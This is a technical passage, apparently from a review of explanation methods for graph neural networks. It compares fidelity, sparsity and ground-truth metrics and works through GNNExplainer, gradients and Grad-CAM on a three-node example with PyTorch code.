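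An edge with the opposite pattern has its best weight between 0 and 1. He and Mishne argue that the penalties, which favour small and nearly binary masks, may still push that weight to 0. A weight of 0 would again match Positive Gradients, because the gradient at 1 is negative.

The account is plausible, but the sign changes alone don't establish it. Repeating the experiment without the penalties would show how much of the similarity they cause. The signs may change so often because the graph classifiers average their node vectors and use layer normalisation, which rescales a vector according to its own mean and spread. Changing one edge can then alter every channel at once, which may reverse the effect of a weight partway through its range. Training the same classifiers without normalisation would test this explanation.

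The theory also explains little about interactions. Its proofs treat each edge separately and mostly assume linear networks with two classes, limits that He and Mishne acknowledge. It can't predict which of two redundant nitro groups GNNExplainer will keep, or how a negation and an adjective affect each other's scores. The similarity results for the four- and five-layer GATs on Graph-SST2 deserve no weight, because those classifiers did no better than chance.

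Signed edge gradients are therefore worth computing alongside any GNNExplainer mask for a trained molecule or sentence classifier. If the two agree on which edges to keep, the gradients add the size of each edge's effect, which the mask lacks. If they disagree, deleting the disputed edges and rerunning the network shows which method better describes the network's behaviour.

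## Scoring an explanation: fidelity, sparsity and ground truth

Fidelity scores measure how a network's output changes when the explanation is removed from a graph, or when everything else is. Ground-truth scores compare the explanation with the part of the graph that is supposed to determine the label. The usual reason for preferring fidelity on real data, given in *Efficient GNN Explanation via Learning Removal-based Attribution* (2023), is that nobody has the true explanations. Computing fidelity requires only the trained network, but the term refers to several different calculations.

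### Fidelity+ and Fidelity-

Suppose an explainer selects a part $S_i$ of graph $G_i$, leaving $G_i \setminus S_i$, and let $p_i$ be the probability that the network gives to class $y_i$. Yuan and colleagues define the probability versions of the two scores, averaged over $N$ graphs, as

$$\text{Fidelity+}^{prob} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \big(p_i(G_i) - p_i(G_i \setminus S_i)\big), \qquad \text{Fidelity-}^{prob} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \big(p_i(G_i) - p_i(S_i)\big)$$

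A high Fidelity+ means that the prediction suffers without the selected part. A low Fidelity- means that the selected part alone preserves it. The accuracy versions replace each probability with 1 if the network predicts class $y_i$ and 0 if it doesn't. With $\hat y(\cdot)$ for the predicted class,

$$\text{Fidelity+}^{acc} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \big(\mathbb{1}[\hat y(G_i)=y_i] - \mathbb{1}[\hat y(G_i \setminus S_i)=y_i]\big)$$

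and Fidelity-$^{acc}$ has $S_i$ in place of $G_i \setminus S_i$.

For example, a network might give "mutagenic" a probability of 0.95 for a whole molecule, 0.55 for the molecule without its nitro group and 0.90 for the nitro group alone. Fidelity+$^{prob}$ is then 0.40 and Fidelity-$^{prob}$ is 0.05, but the accuracy versions of both are 0 because the predicted class never changes.

The accuracy version also depends on whether $y_i$ is the predicted class or the true one. Yuan and colleagues use the predicted class, so their Fidelity+$^{acc}$ is the share of graphs whose prediction changes. Kakkad and colleagues call this share the probability of necessity. Their probability of sufficiency, the share of graphs that keep their predicted class when only the explanation remains, is 1 minus Fidelity-$^{acc}$. *GInX-Eval* (Amara, El-Assady and Ying, 2023) uses the true class instead. If removing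 the explanation changes 20 of 100 predictions, ten from right to wrong and ten from wrong to right, the formula above gives 0.2 with predicted classes and 0 with true ones.

Some papers avoid such cancellation by averaging absolute differences, but this changes which explanations score well. If GNNExplainer's subgraph raises the probability from 0.80 to 0.95, the signed Fidelity- is −0.15, which is better than a score of 0, which means the probability didn't change. The absolute version is 0.15, the same as if the probability had fallen to 0.65.

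The names of the metrics can also mislead. *BAGEL* also uses two terms from research on text: comprehensiveness, the fall in probability after removing the explanation, and sufficiency, the fall after keeping only the explanation. A low sufficiency is therefore good. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (2022), Fidelity+ starts from an empty graph and adds the highest-scoring features one by one, while Fidelity- removes edges in order of importance. A fast fall under this version of Fidelity- is a good result, which is the opposite of the usual reading.

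In 2019, Pope and colleagues, whom Yuan and colleagues credit with Fidelity+, measured fidelity as the fall in accuracy after removing every node that scored above 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. If a method gives most atoms small scores above this threshold, the test removes most of the molecule, and the method will probably get a high fidelity for that reason alone. Their figures aren't comparable with later ones, which are mostly falls in probability after removing a fixed share of each graph.

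### Necessary and sufficient explanations

Fidelity+ tests whether an explanation is necessary, and Fidelity- tests whether it is sufficient. *The GECo algorithm for Graph Neural Networks Explanation* (2024) states that removing a necessary explanation changes the prediction, and that a sufficient one leads to the original prediction by itself.

An explanation can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose a molecule has two nitro groups, and the network predicts "mutagenic" if it finds at least one. Either group alone is sufficient, so an explanation that marks one of them has a Fidelity- of about 0. Its Fidelity+ is also about 0, because removing the marked group leaves the other, so the marked group isn't necessary. If the network instead requires both groups, marking one of them gives a high Fidelity+ and a high Fidelity-. Reporting only one of the two scores would make one of these explanations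 look perfect.

Amara, Ying and Zhang (2022), in *GraphFramEx*, combine the two scores into one, the characterization score. It is a weighted harmonic mean, and *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022) gives the version with equal weights:

$$\text{charact} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{Fidelity+} \cdot (1 - \text{Fidelity-})}{\text{Fidelity+} + (1 - \text{Fidelity-})}$$

A Fidelity+ of 0.55 and a Fidelity- of 0.05 give a score of 0.70. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so an explanation has to do well on both tests. This is harsh when the evidence is redundant. Marking one of two interchangeable nitro groups scores 0, even though that group is a correct and compact reason for the prediction. Marking one of two groups that the network requires together scores about 0.50 if both fidelities are 0.55. The formula also assumes values between 0 and 1, but signed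 fidelities can fall outside this range.

Before scoring an explanation with GraphFramEx, the user chooses whether to explain the model or the phenomenon, whether to use a soft or hard mask, and how to reduce the mask's size.

### Sparsity, and why it has to match

Sparsity is the share of the graph that the explanation leaves out:

$$\text{Sparsity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left(1 - \frac{|S_i|}{|G_i|}\right)$$

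where $|S_i|$ and $|G_i|$ count the selected elements and all elements. Without it, fidelity is easy to beat. An explainer that selects the whole graph has a Fidelity- of exactly 0, and its Fidelity+ is as high as an empty graph allows. Yuan and colleagues therefore recommend comparing methods only at the same sparsity.

Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, give a real example from networks that produce their own explanations. A GAT on Mutagenicity kept its predicted class on all but 0.37% of molecules, which looks like excellent fidelity, but its explanations had an average edge weight of 0.89. The paper calls this average "soft sparsity", and a lower value means a sparser explanation.

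When one method scores atoms and another scores bonds, their sparsity has to match after any conversion between the two. In nitrobenzene, the nitro group's three atoms are a third of the molecule's nine, which gives a node sparsity of 0.67. The group's three bonds, counting the one to the ring, are also a third of the total, but they touch four atoms. Converting these bonds into a node mask by taking their endpoints therefore lowers the sparsity to 0.56 and gives the bond-based method an extra atom.

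Sparsity is also hard to set exactly on short sentences. A sparsity of 0.7 on the five-word sentence "the film is not good" would mean keeping one and a half words, so the actual sparsity is 0.8 or 0.6, depending on how the program rounds.

### What "removing" a part means

A researcher can remove an atom by deleting it along with its bonds, by setting its features to zero, or by deleting its bonds and leaving the atom in place. Suppose a network ignores bonds entirely, and its logit for "mutagenic" minus its logit for the other class is nine times the share of oxygen atoms, minus 1. Nitrobenzene has two oxygens among nine atoms, so the difference is 1 and the probability of "mutagenic" is 0.73. With the three nitro atoms as the explanation, the scores are:

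| How the part is removed | Fidelity+ | Fidelity- |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the atoms | 0.46 | −0.26 |
| Set the atoms' features to zero | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| Delete only the bonds | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Deleting the ring leaves two oxygens among three atoms, which raises the probability to 0.99. Zeroing the ring's features keeps all nine atoms, so the share of oxygen stays the same. Deleting bonds doesn't change the prediction because this network never uses them, and a reader would wrongly conclude from the Fidelity+ of 0 that the nitro group is unimportant.

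The choice of removal method still matters in real networks, which do use bonds. Amara and colleagues compared hard removal, which deletes edges from the graph, with soft removal, which keeps the edges and nodes but sets the edge weights to zero. When they ranked explainers by faithfulness (1 minus the average absolute Fidelity-), the top three differed between hard and soft removal on five of six datasets. Zeroing a node's features doesn't fully remove it either. The node still counts in an average readout, and in a network with bias terms it can still send messages from the second layer onwards.

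### Comparing with a ground truth

When a ground truth exists, the most common score is AUROC. If we pair each part of the graph inside the ground truth with each part outside it, AUROC is the share of pairs in which the explainer scores the inside part higher. Random scores get 0.5 on average. Jaccard overlap, which requires a hard mask, divides the number of parts in both the explanation and the ground truth by the number in at least one of them.

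Suppose the ground truth for nitrobenzene is the nitro group, and an explainer gives 0.9 to each oxygen, 0.5 to the carbon next to the group, 0.3 to the nitrogen and 0.1 to each of the other five carbons. Of the 18 pairs of one nitro atom and one carbon, the explainer ranks one wrongly (the nitrogen below the neighbouring carbon), so the AUROC is 0.94. The top three atoms are the two oxygens and the carbon next to the group. Two of these are in the ground truth, and the two sets together contain four atoms, so the Jaccard overlap is 0.5.

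The gap between the two scores widens when the ground truth is small. If two of 60 edges are correct and an explainer ranks them sixth and seventh, the AUROC is 0.91, but none of the top five edges is correct. The ground truth on MUTAG is similarly small, covering 3.9% of a molecule's edges on average in *GInX-Eval*. A high AUROC there doesn't guarantee that the top few bonds belong to the right group.

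AUROC can also change depending on whether a program computes one value per graph and averages them, or pools the edges of all graphs first. Pooling compares scores across graphs, so raw gradients, whose scale varies with the network's confidence, can get a lower AUROC than rescaled gradients that rank the edges within each graph the same way. A graph with no ground-truth edges has no AUROC of its own, but its edges still count when pooled.

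Published scores against the same ground truth vary widely. On BA-shapes, the artificial graph with attached houses, Yuan and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.88 for GNNExplainer, while *Efficient GNN Explanation via Learning Removal-based Attribution* reports an AUROC of 0.448, worse than random. All four explainers in that comparison scored between 0.447 and 0.517, which suggests that the low score was due to the network or the setup rather than GNNExplainer. Longa and colleagues complain that new papers often introduce their own benchmarks or metrics, which makes it hard to compare results across papers.

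### When the ground truth is wrong

Scoring an explainer against ground truth compares a description of the network with a description of the labels. Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, identified several situations in which this difference makes the comparison misleading, and Chaszczewicz summarises them.

A network may rely on something other than the ground-truth motif. Suppose each graph contains either motif A or motif B. A network can learn to detect only B and use its bias terms to predict "A" whenever B is absent. It never uses motif A, so an explainer that fails to highlight A is correct but gets a low score. A molecule classifier could similarly detect detoxifying groups and predict "mutagenic" by default.

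A prediction may have more than one adequate explanation. If a graph contains two copies of the evidence, the network may need only one, so an explainer can't be expected to recover both. The network may also need only part of the ground-truth motif. Himmelhuber et al. (2021), in *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations*, found that a square or a triangle from the house motif in BA-shapes led to the correct prediction about as reliably as the whole house. They propose redefining the ground truth as the most compact motif with the lowest entropy. This definition better matches the evidence the network uses, but it would probably favour GNNExplainer, which searches for almost the same thing.

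The network may also be too weak to have learned the motif, as some of He and Mishne's MUTAG classifiers may have been.

Scoring against a ground truth can also overrate an explainer. Faber and colleagues warn about trivial explanations, such as marking a node's nearest neighbours, that match the ground truth without using the network at all. In molecules, a rule that marks every nitrogen and oxygen atom would do well against a ground truth of nitro and amino groups, whatever the network had learned. Including such a rule as a baseline shows how much of an explainer's score could come from the element types alone.

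Faber and colleagues recommend artificial benchmarks designed to avoid these problems, and their code includes three, named infection, community and saturation. *B-XAIC Dataset* (2025) aims for similar control with real molecules by choosing tasks where the reason for each label is known. This solves the problem of unknown chemistry but doesn't by itself ensure that a network uses the intended reason.

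Evidence on whether fidelity and ground truth rank explainers alike is mixed. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) combined the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency into one score, which correlated strongly with ground-truth scores on BA-shapes, another artificial dataset and a version of MUTAG. The paper concludes that the combined score can be used when there is no ground truth. Amara and colleagues, however, found that faithfulness disagreed with ground truth. On four of the five datasets with a ground truth, the ground truth itself had a faithfulness of only about 0.5, and on one of them random scores ranked first. Faithfulness measures only sufficiency, which may explain part of the conflict, but Amara and colleagues suspect a deeper problem with the altered graphs.

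### Graphs the network never saw

When a network trained on whole molecules is given half a molecule, or a nitro group alone, its predicted probability may fall because the input is unlike its training data rather than because evidence was removed. This problem is called distribution shift. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2023) uses MUTAG as its example. An NO₂ group has two edges, far fewer than any molecule in the dataset, so the network's output for it is unreliable.

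Amara and colleagues looked at how a GIN trained on MUTAG represents such fragments. The vectors for explanations of toxic molecules lay closer to those of non-toxic molecules than to those of toxic ones. The network labelled the fragments non-toxic even when they were valid toxic groups, so a correct explanation gets a poor Fidelity- score.

They also ran a check with an "inverse" explainer, which ranks the edges outside the ground truth first. If those edges carry no information, removing them should not affect accuracy. On MUTAG, removing them lowered accuracy, but the drop disappeared after they trained the network further on the reduced graphs. This is good evidence that distribution shift caused the drop.

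The direction of the error depends on how the network classifies strange graphs. If it tends to classify them as non-mutagenic, removing any large part of a mutagenic molecule lowers the probability of "mutagenic", and a useless explanation gets a high Fidelity+. For a molecule that the network already classifies as non-mutagenic, removing even the right part may change nothing. Averaging over both classes hides this difference, so fidelity is worth reporting separately for each class.

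Tai and colleagues argue that Fidelity+ is less reliable than Fidelity-, because training never includes the graph left after removing the explanation. Their argument applies to networks that generate their own explanations and train on them. An ordinary GNN is trained on neither the explanation alone nor the graph without it. At a sparsity of 0.7, Fidelity+ leaves 70% of the molecule and Fidelity- leaves 30%, so Fidelity- is probably less reliable for an ordinary GNN.

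Sentences may be less vulnerable than molecules, because Graph-SST2's training set includes many short phrases. But three words from different parts of a sentence form a disconnected graph, which no parse of a real phrase would produce.

### Removing fewer edges at a time

Zheng and colleagues' remedy, robust fidelity, keeps the altered graphs close to the originals. To test necessity, it deletes each edge of the explanation with a small probability $\alpha_1$. To test sufficiency, it keeps the whole explanation and also keeps each other edge with a high probability $\alpha_2$. It repeats the random draw many times and averages the falls in probability:

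$$\text{Fid}_{\alpha_1,+} = \mathbb{E}\big[p(G) - p(G - E_{\alpha_1}(S))\big], \qquad \text{Fid}_{\alpha_2,-} = \mathbb{E}\big[p(G) - p(S + E_{\alpha_2}(G - S))\big]$$

$E_\alpha$ picks each edge of a graph independently with probability $\alpha$. Setting $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0$ gives ordinary fidelity. Setting $\alpha_1 = 0$ and $\alpha_2 = 1$ leaves every graph unchanged, so both scores are 0. Zheng and colleagues used $\alpha_1 = 0.1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0.9$, with 50 draws.

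To test the scores, they took ground-truth explanations and damaged them by deleting some correct edges and adding some wrong ones. A good metric should get steadily worse as the damage increases. They measured this with Spearman's rank correlation between the metric and the number of edge changes. On MUTAG the results were:

| | Ideal value | GCN | GIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity+ | −1 | −0.19 | −1.00 |
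| Robust Fidelity+ | −1 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Fidelity- | 1 | −0.28 | 0.89 |
| Robust Fidelity- | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For the GCN, ordinary fidelity was nearly useless, and Fidelity- correlated slightly in the wrong direction. For the GIN, ordinary fidelity worked almost as well as the robust version, so the harm from distribution shift depends on the network. The perfect correlations are slightly weaker evidence than they look, because each ranks only six levels of damage, averaged over ten explanations per level. On one artificial dataset, Tree-Grid with a GIN, both ordinary and robust scores ranked the explanations backwards. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the GIN generalised poorly there.

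The method assumes that a network is reliable on graphs that differ from real ones by only a few edges. Its proof also assumes that a single motif determines each class, and that the chance of a correct prediction falls as the number of changed edges grows. These assumptions are not obviously true of molecules, where cutting one bond can break a ring or detach a group.

Small explanations make the score noisy. With $\alpha_1 = 0.1$ and an explanation of two bonds, 81% of draws remove nothing, so only nine or ten of 50 draws give any information.

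Removing only a few edges also makes the test less sensitive when evidence is redundant. Suppose an explanation correctly marks both of two interchangeable nitro groups, each with two nitrogen–oxygen bonds, and losing either bond disables a group. Ordinary Fidelity+ removes all four bonds and records the full fall. Robust Fidelity+ disables both groups in only about 4% of draws, so it records about 4% of the fall, compared with 19% for a molecule whose single nitro group is decisive. Gradients have the same saturation problem. Robust fidelity also doesn't correct for the size of the explanation, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that selecting the whole graph still gives a trivially good score.

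### Retraining without the important part

GInX-Eval instead lets the network get used to the reduced graphs. It adapts a procedure that Hooker and colleagues developed for image classifiers:

1. Run the explainer on every training and test graph, and rank the edges of each.
2. Remove the top 10% of edges from every graph.
3. Train the existing network further on the reduced training graphs.
4. Measure its accuracy on the reduced test graphs. The GInX score is 1 minus this accuracy.
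5. Repeat with the top 20%, 30% and so on.

If accuracy falls even after further training, the removed edges held information that the rest of the graph couldn't replace. A second score, EdgeRank, is higher for explainers that rank such edges first. It adds up the increases in the GInX score from step to step, with a weight of 1 for the first 10% of edges, 0.9 for the next 10%, and so on down to 0.2. A total increase of 0.3 adds 0.3 to EdgeRank if it all comes at the first step, but 0.06 if it all comes at the last.

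The procedure worked well on BA-HouseGrid, an artificial dataset where a house or a grid determines the class. Removing the ground-truth edges sharply reduced accuracy after the first 10% of edges, while removing the edges selected by the inverse explainer did not reduce it. Without further training, accuracy fell in both cases.

The main objection is that the network after step 3 is no longer the one being explained. If the original network relied on nitro groups and the retrained one switches to bromine, accuracy may hardly fall, and an explainer that correctly marked the nitro groups gets a low score. GInX-Eval therefore measures how much information about the label the marked edges hold that the rest of the graph can't supply. This is closer to being true to the data than true to the model, a distinction Chen and colleagues use in their experiments with Shapley values.

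A retrained network can also learn to predict the class from the pattern of removed edges. If an explainer tends to remove rings from one class and chains from the other, the network can use what is missing to tell the classes apart. Accuracy then stays high even though the removed edges were important.

Amara and colleagues point out a related difficulty with correlated edges. If several edges are interchangeable, accuracy may not change until the last one is removed, and then drop suddenly. MUTAG seems to contain much of this redundancy, since accuracy was still 85% after half the edges were removed at random. On every dataset with a ground truth except Benzene, removing random edges lowered accuracy about as much as removing the ground truth. A test that can't clearly distinguish the ground truth from random edges has little power to distinguish between two reasonable explainers.

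If a mask has many zeros, the procedure can run out of edges with non-zero scores, after which it picks edges to remove arbitrarily. Comparisons therefore make sense only up to the share of non-zero edges in the sparsest mask. On MUTAG, Amara and colleagues compare methods after removing 10% of edges, already more than twice as many as the ground truth contains. They recommend using GInX-Eval to validate other metrics rather than for routine use, because each explainer requires its own series of training runs.

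### Disturbing everything except the explanation

Fang and colleagues (2023) proposed a measure called OAR, which Zheng and colleagues describe as an analysis of adversarial robustness. If an explanation contains enough information for the network to make its prediction, the prediction should stay much the same when the rest of the graph changes. OAR tests this by holding the explanation fixed and randomly changing the rest of the graph many times. It then averages the resulting predictions, giving less weight to altered graphs that a generative model, trained on the original graphs, estimates to be less typical.

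OAR does not change the network's weights, which is an advantage over retraining. But it relies on a generative model to detect unusual graphs, and MUTAG's 188 molecules are very few for training one. OAR also tests only sufficiency. An explanation that includes many unnecessary edges leaves fewer edges to perturb, so explanations must still be compared at equal sparsity.

A simpler alternative is to replace features instead of deleting them. *BAGEL* fills the unselected features with random values and measures how well the prediction is preserved. *A Polynomial Architecture–Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann–Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shuffles features between the nodes of a graph and averages the result over ten shuffles. Every feature vector then occurs in real data, and the graph's structure does not change.

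The combinations can still be impossible, such as a hydrogen atom in the middle of a ring. On Graph-SST2, a word's replacement vector comes from the same sentence, so it may carry much of the sentiment that the test is meant to remove.

### How recent papers use fidelity

Researchers still use fidelity despite these criticisms. Feng and colleagues report Fidelity+ and Fidelity- on Mutagenicity, Graph-SST2 and three other datasets. They cite the work on distribution shift and accept that such shift may affect their scores, but argue that fidelity is still useful for comparing methods under a shared procedure. For each method, they explain the predicted class of the same correctly classified graphs at matched sparsity. They don't treat the scores as evidence that an explanation is correct in human terms.

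Tai and colleagues report Fidelity- but rely mainly on AUROC, citing Faber and colleagues for the view that a trustworthy ground truth is the more direct test where one exists. The two measures can disagree. When Tai and colleagues used their method for removing unstable edges from explanations, AUROC for the GAT on Mutagenicity rose from 91.7 to 93.1, but Fidelity- worsened from 0.37% to 1.22%. They attribute such conflicts to distribution shift and to fidelity's bias toward redundant edges. They also say that earlier work verified their ground truths against what self-interpretable networks use. That is the right check, but it doesn't carry over to an ordinary GNN trained on the same molecules. *B-XAIC Dataset* takes the strongest position, arguing that metrics derived from the data lack a direct link to faithfulness.

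Feng and colleagues' position is reasonable for explainers applied to the same network, but a shared procedure can still cause more distribution shift for some explainers than for others. One explainer may select a connected group whose removal leaves an almost normal molecule, while another selects scattered bonds whose removal leaves fragments. The second will probably get a higher Fidelity+ even if its bonds matter no more to the prediction. Comparing each explainer with random selections of the same size and connectedness would show how much of its score comes from breaking up the graph.

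## One small graph explained by all three methods

On a graph of three nodes, one can compute every score by hand and check it by changing the graph and running the network again. The graph here is a path, a–b–c, with two features per node. The network has one layer, in effect a GIN layer without biases. Each node adds its neighbours' features to its own to get $s = (s_1, s_2)$, and then computes two channels:

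$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(s_1 - s_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(s_2)$$

The readout averages each channel over the nodes, and the classifier computes $z = 2\,\bar h_1 - 0.6\,\bar h_2$. This $z$ is the difference between two classes' logits, so the predicted class has probability $1/(1+e^{-z})$.

| Node | Features | $s$ | $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (3, 0) | (3, 1) | (2, 1) |
| b | (0, 1) | (3, 2) | (1, 2) |
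| c | (0, 1) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |

The channel averages are 1 and 5/3, so $z = 2 - 1 = 1$ and the probability is 0.731. The first feature counts for the class and the second counts against it. Only node a has the first feature, so a good explanation should rank that node first.

### Scoring the nodes

Each unit of $h_1$ at any node adds 2/3 to $z$, and each unit of $h_2$ subtracts 0.2. The first channel is active at a and b but not at c, where $s_1 - s_2$ is −2. Node a's features reach a and b, node b's reach all three nodes, and node c's reach b and c. Summing their effects on $z$ gives gradients of (1.33, −1.73) for a, (1.33, −1.93) for b and (0.67, −1.07) for c.

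| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 2.19 | 2.35 | 1.26 |
| Norm without negative entries | 1.33 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| Gradient times input | 4.00 | −1.93 | −1.07 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.13 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Fidelity+ (zeroing the node's features) | 0.462 | −0.218 | −0.157 |
| Fidelity- (zeroing the other nodes' features) | −0.251 | 0.377 | 0.330 |

The gradient norm wrongly ranks b first. Zeroing b's features raises the probability from 0.731 to 0.949, so b counts against the class. Its large norm comes mostly from the gradient's negative entry for the second feature, and the norm ignores sign.

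Discarding the negative entries only ties node a with node b. Kakkad and colleagues give the usual intuition for clipping negative gradients: positive and negative gradients have opposing effects, so using both could make an explanation less accurate. Here clipping removes both the sign and the size of b's contribution, leaving only b's gradient for the first feature, which b doesn't have. Guided backpropagation, which clips during the backward pass, produces the same tie.

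Gradient times input gets the signs right for all three nodes. Its scores add up to 4 − 1.93 − 1.07 = 1, which is the value of $z$. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) proves that the scores add up to the output in any ReLU network without biases. In a network with biases, the biases account for the difference between the sum and the logit, so a mismatch isn't necessarily a bug.

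The scores add up to $z$, but they don't all correctly predict the effect of removing a node. The scores for b and c are exact, since zeroing their features raises $z$ by 1.93 and 1.07. Node a's score of 4 implies that $z$ will fall from 1 to −3, but it falls only to −1. As node a's first feature shrinks from 3, the first channel switches off at b when the feature reaches 2 and at a when it reaches 1, after which shrinking it further doesn't lower $z$. Integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline would give the same three scores. Without biases, shrinking all the features together leaves the same channels active all the way to zero, so the average gradient equals the gradient at the original input.

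### Why Grad-CAM gives b a positive score

Grad-CAM ranks a first, but it also gives b a positive score, although b's own features count against the class. This happens because b's last-layer vector, (1, 2), already contains a's features after only one round of message passing. b's score is 2/3 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.27, and removing that vector from the readout total does lower $z$ by 0.27. The score is therefore accurate for the last layer but misleading about the input.

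Node c scores −0.40 before ReLU and 0 after it. *Unveiling Molecular Moieties through Hierarchical Grad-CAM Graph Explainability* (2024), a study of bioactive molecules, drops ReLU, adds up the maps from three layers, rescales the total to the range 0 to 1, and keeps atoms above 0.7. The same rescaling turns this graph's single map from 1.13, 0.27 and −0.40 into 1, 0.43 and 0. Node c is again at 0, so the negative evidence is visible only in the scores before rescaling.

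A Grad-CAM map for the other class, whose logit is −$z$, would also recover c, giving it a score of 0.40 and the other two nodes 0. The gradient norm gives the same map for both classes. Pope, Kolouri and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering Molecular Functional Groups Using Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured this kind of difference as "contrastivity", the number of atoms that only one of the two maps marks, divided by the number that at least one marks. Grad-CAM gets 1 here and the gradient norm gets 0. Grad-CAM was also the most contrastive method in their molecule experiments. But when the two logits are exact opposites, any signed score followed by ReLU gets 1, even if the scores are random, so high contrastivity isn't evidence that a map is correct.

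This code reproduces the node scores:

```python
import torch
A = torch.tensor([[0., 1, 0], [1, 0, 1], [0, 1, 0]])
x = torch.tensor([[3., 0], [0, 1], [0, 1]], requires_grad=True)

s = x + A @ x
h = torch.stack([s[:, 0] - s[:, 1], s[:, 1]], dim=1).relu()
z = h.mean(dim=0) @ torch.tensor([2., -0.6])     # 1.0
gx, gh = torch.autograd.grad(z, [x, h])

norm        = gx.norm(dim=1)                     # 2.19, 2.35, 1.26
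times_input = (gx * x).sum(dim=1)                # 4.00, -1.93, -1.07
grad_cam    = (h @ gh.mean(dim=0)).relu()        # 1.13, 0.27, 0.00
```

The fidelity scores depend on how a node is removed, even in this small graph. Deleting a node outright, so that the readout averages over two nodes instead of three, gives a Fidelity+ of 0.500 for a, −0.206 for b and −0.237 for c. Node a still ranks first, but b and c have swapped ranks.

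### Scoring the edges

Give the edge a–b a weight $\omega_{ab}$ that applies in both directions, and b–c a weight $\omega_{bc}$. With both weights at 1, the gradient of $z$ is 1.13 for a–b and −1.07 for b–c. The graph has only four possible sets of edges, so one can simply try them all:

| Edges kept | $z$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.00 | 0.731 |
| Only a–b | 2.07 | 0.888 |
| Only b–c | 1.20 | 0.769 |
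| Neither | 1.60 | 0.832 |

The best mask keeps only a–b, which is also the only edge with a positive gradient. Yet removing a–b from the full graph strengthens the prediction, raising $z$ from 1 to 1.2.

This happens because the edge carries two messages with opposite effects on the output. The message from b to a carries the second feature and lowers the output by 0.87, so removing it raises the output by that amount. The message from a to b carries the first feature, with a gradient of 2, but b's first channel is only 1 above zero, so removing this message lowers the output by just 2/3. Removing the edge therefore raises the output by 0.87 − 0.67 = 0.20.

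If b–c is already gone, b's first channel is 2 above zero, and the message from a to b is worth 1.33. The edge a–b then adds 0.47 to $z$ instead of subtracting 0.20. Its effect depends on whether b–c is present, so a single score for a–b cannot describe it.

The edge a–b is therefore a sufficient explanation but not a necessary one. Keeping only a–b gives a Fidelity- of −0.157, and removing it gives a Fidelity+ of −0.037. Sufficiency is easy to meet here, though, because the network predicts the same class for all four edge sets, including the empty one. Node a's own features reach the readout without any edges, so a node mask suits this prediction better than an edge mask.

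### Where the search ends

GNNExplainer doesn't try every edge set. It moves both weights gradually, and what it finds depends on the shape of $z$ between the four corners:

$$z = \begin{cases} 0.93 + 1.13\,\omega_{ab} - 1.07\,\omega_{bc} & \text{if } 3\omega_{ab} > 1 + \omega_{bc} \\ 1.60 - 0.87\,\omega_{ab} - 0.40\,\omega_{bc} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The condition tests whether b's first channel is active. If it is, raising $\omega_{ab}$ and lowering $\omega_{bc}$ both increase $z$, and the search moves toward the best mask. If it isn't, lowering either weight increases $z$, and the search moves toward the empty mask, where $z$ is 1.60. The empty mask is a local optimum because any small change to it lowers $z$.

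The two sides of the condition are equal when both weights are 0.5, so the usual starting point lies exactly on the boundary. Starting at $\omega_{ab} = 0.6$ and $\omega_{bc} = 0.5$ leads to the best mask, while starting at 0.4 and 0.5 leads to the empty one. Random starting values centred on 0.5 fall on each side of the boundary half the time. Without the randomness, the search would start at exactly 0.5 and 0.5 and always end with the empty mask, because PyTorch takes the slope of ReLU at zero to be 0.

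Ying and colleagues acknowledge that the search ends in local optima and report that these are often good explanations. The empty mask is good by their loss, since it gives the class a higher probability (0.832) than the full graph does, but it contains no edges. Averaging each node's edges converts the masks to node scores. The best mask then gives a, b and c scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, the same order as Grad-CAM, and the empty mask gives all three a score of 0.

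The edge a–b also fails to meet the condition under which He, Mishne and colleagues proved that GNNExplainer follows the sign of the gradient. With b–c held at 1, the gradient for a–b is positive when the weight of a–b is above 2/3 and negative when it is below. Such sign changes were common in their graph classifiers, where layer normalisation may have caused them. The network here has no normalisation, and the sign changes because a single ReLU switches off partway through the weight's range.

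These calculations leave out the penalties, which make another outcome possible. Under the default settings in PyTorch Geometric, with one weight per edge, the entropy penalty is strong enough to push $\omega_{bc}$ upwards if it starts at 0.7 or higher, as it would in about 15% of runs on a graph of this size. The search then keeps b–c, even though that edge lowers $z$ at any weight. A weaker entropy penalty prevents this, but the boundary at 0.5 remains.

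### One weight per direction

DIG has an option to give both directions of an edge the same weight, as the calculation above assumes. PyTorch Geometric gives each direction its own weight, which changes the answer. The gradients at full weight are then:

| Message | Gradient |
|---|---|
| a to b | 2.00 |
| b to a | −0.87 |
| c to b | −0.87 |
| b to c | −0.20 |

The best mask now keeps only the message from a to b, which raises $z$ to 2.93 and the probability to 0.949. This explains the prediction more clearly than "keep a–b" because it separates the message that raises $z$ from the one that lowers it.

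Separate weights can also let the search recover from a bad start. When b's first channel is off, the weight on the message from a to b has zero gradient and stays still, while the weight from c to b falls. This can switch the channel back on, and the weight from a to b then starts to rise.

However, PyTorch Geometric may not report this recovery. Its code records which edges have a non-zero gradient in the first step and sets all others to zero in the final mask, on the assumption that they are irrelevant to the prediction. This makes sense for edges too far from a node to influence it. But in this example, b's first channel is off in half of all starts, and in those runs the final mask gives the most useful message a score of 0, whatever the search later found. Comparing the mask with edge gradients at the original graph would reveal the mistake, because the edge with the largest gradient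 would have a score of exactly zero.

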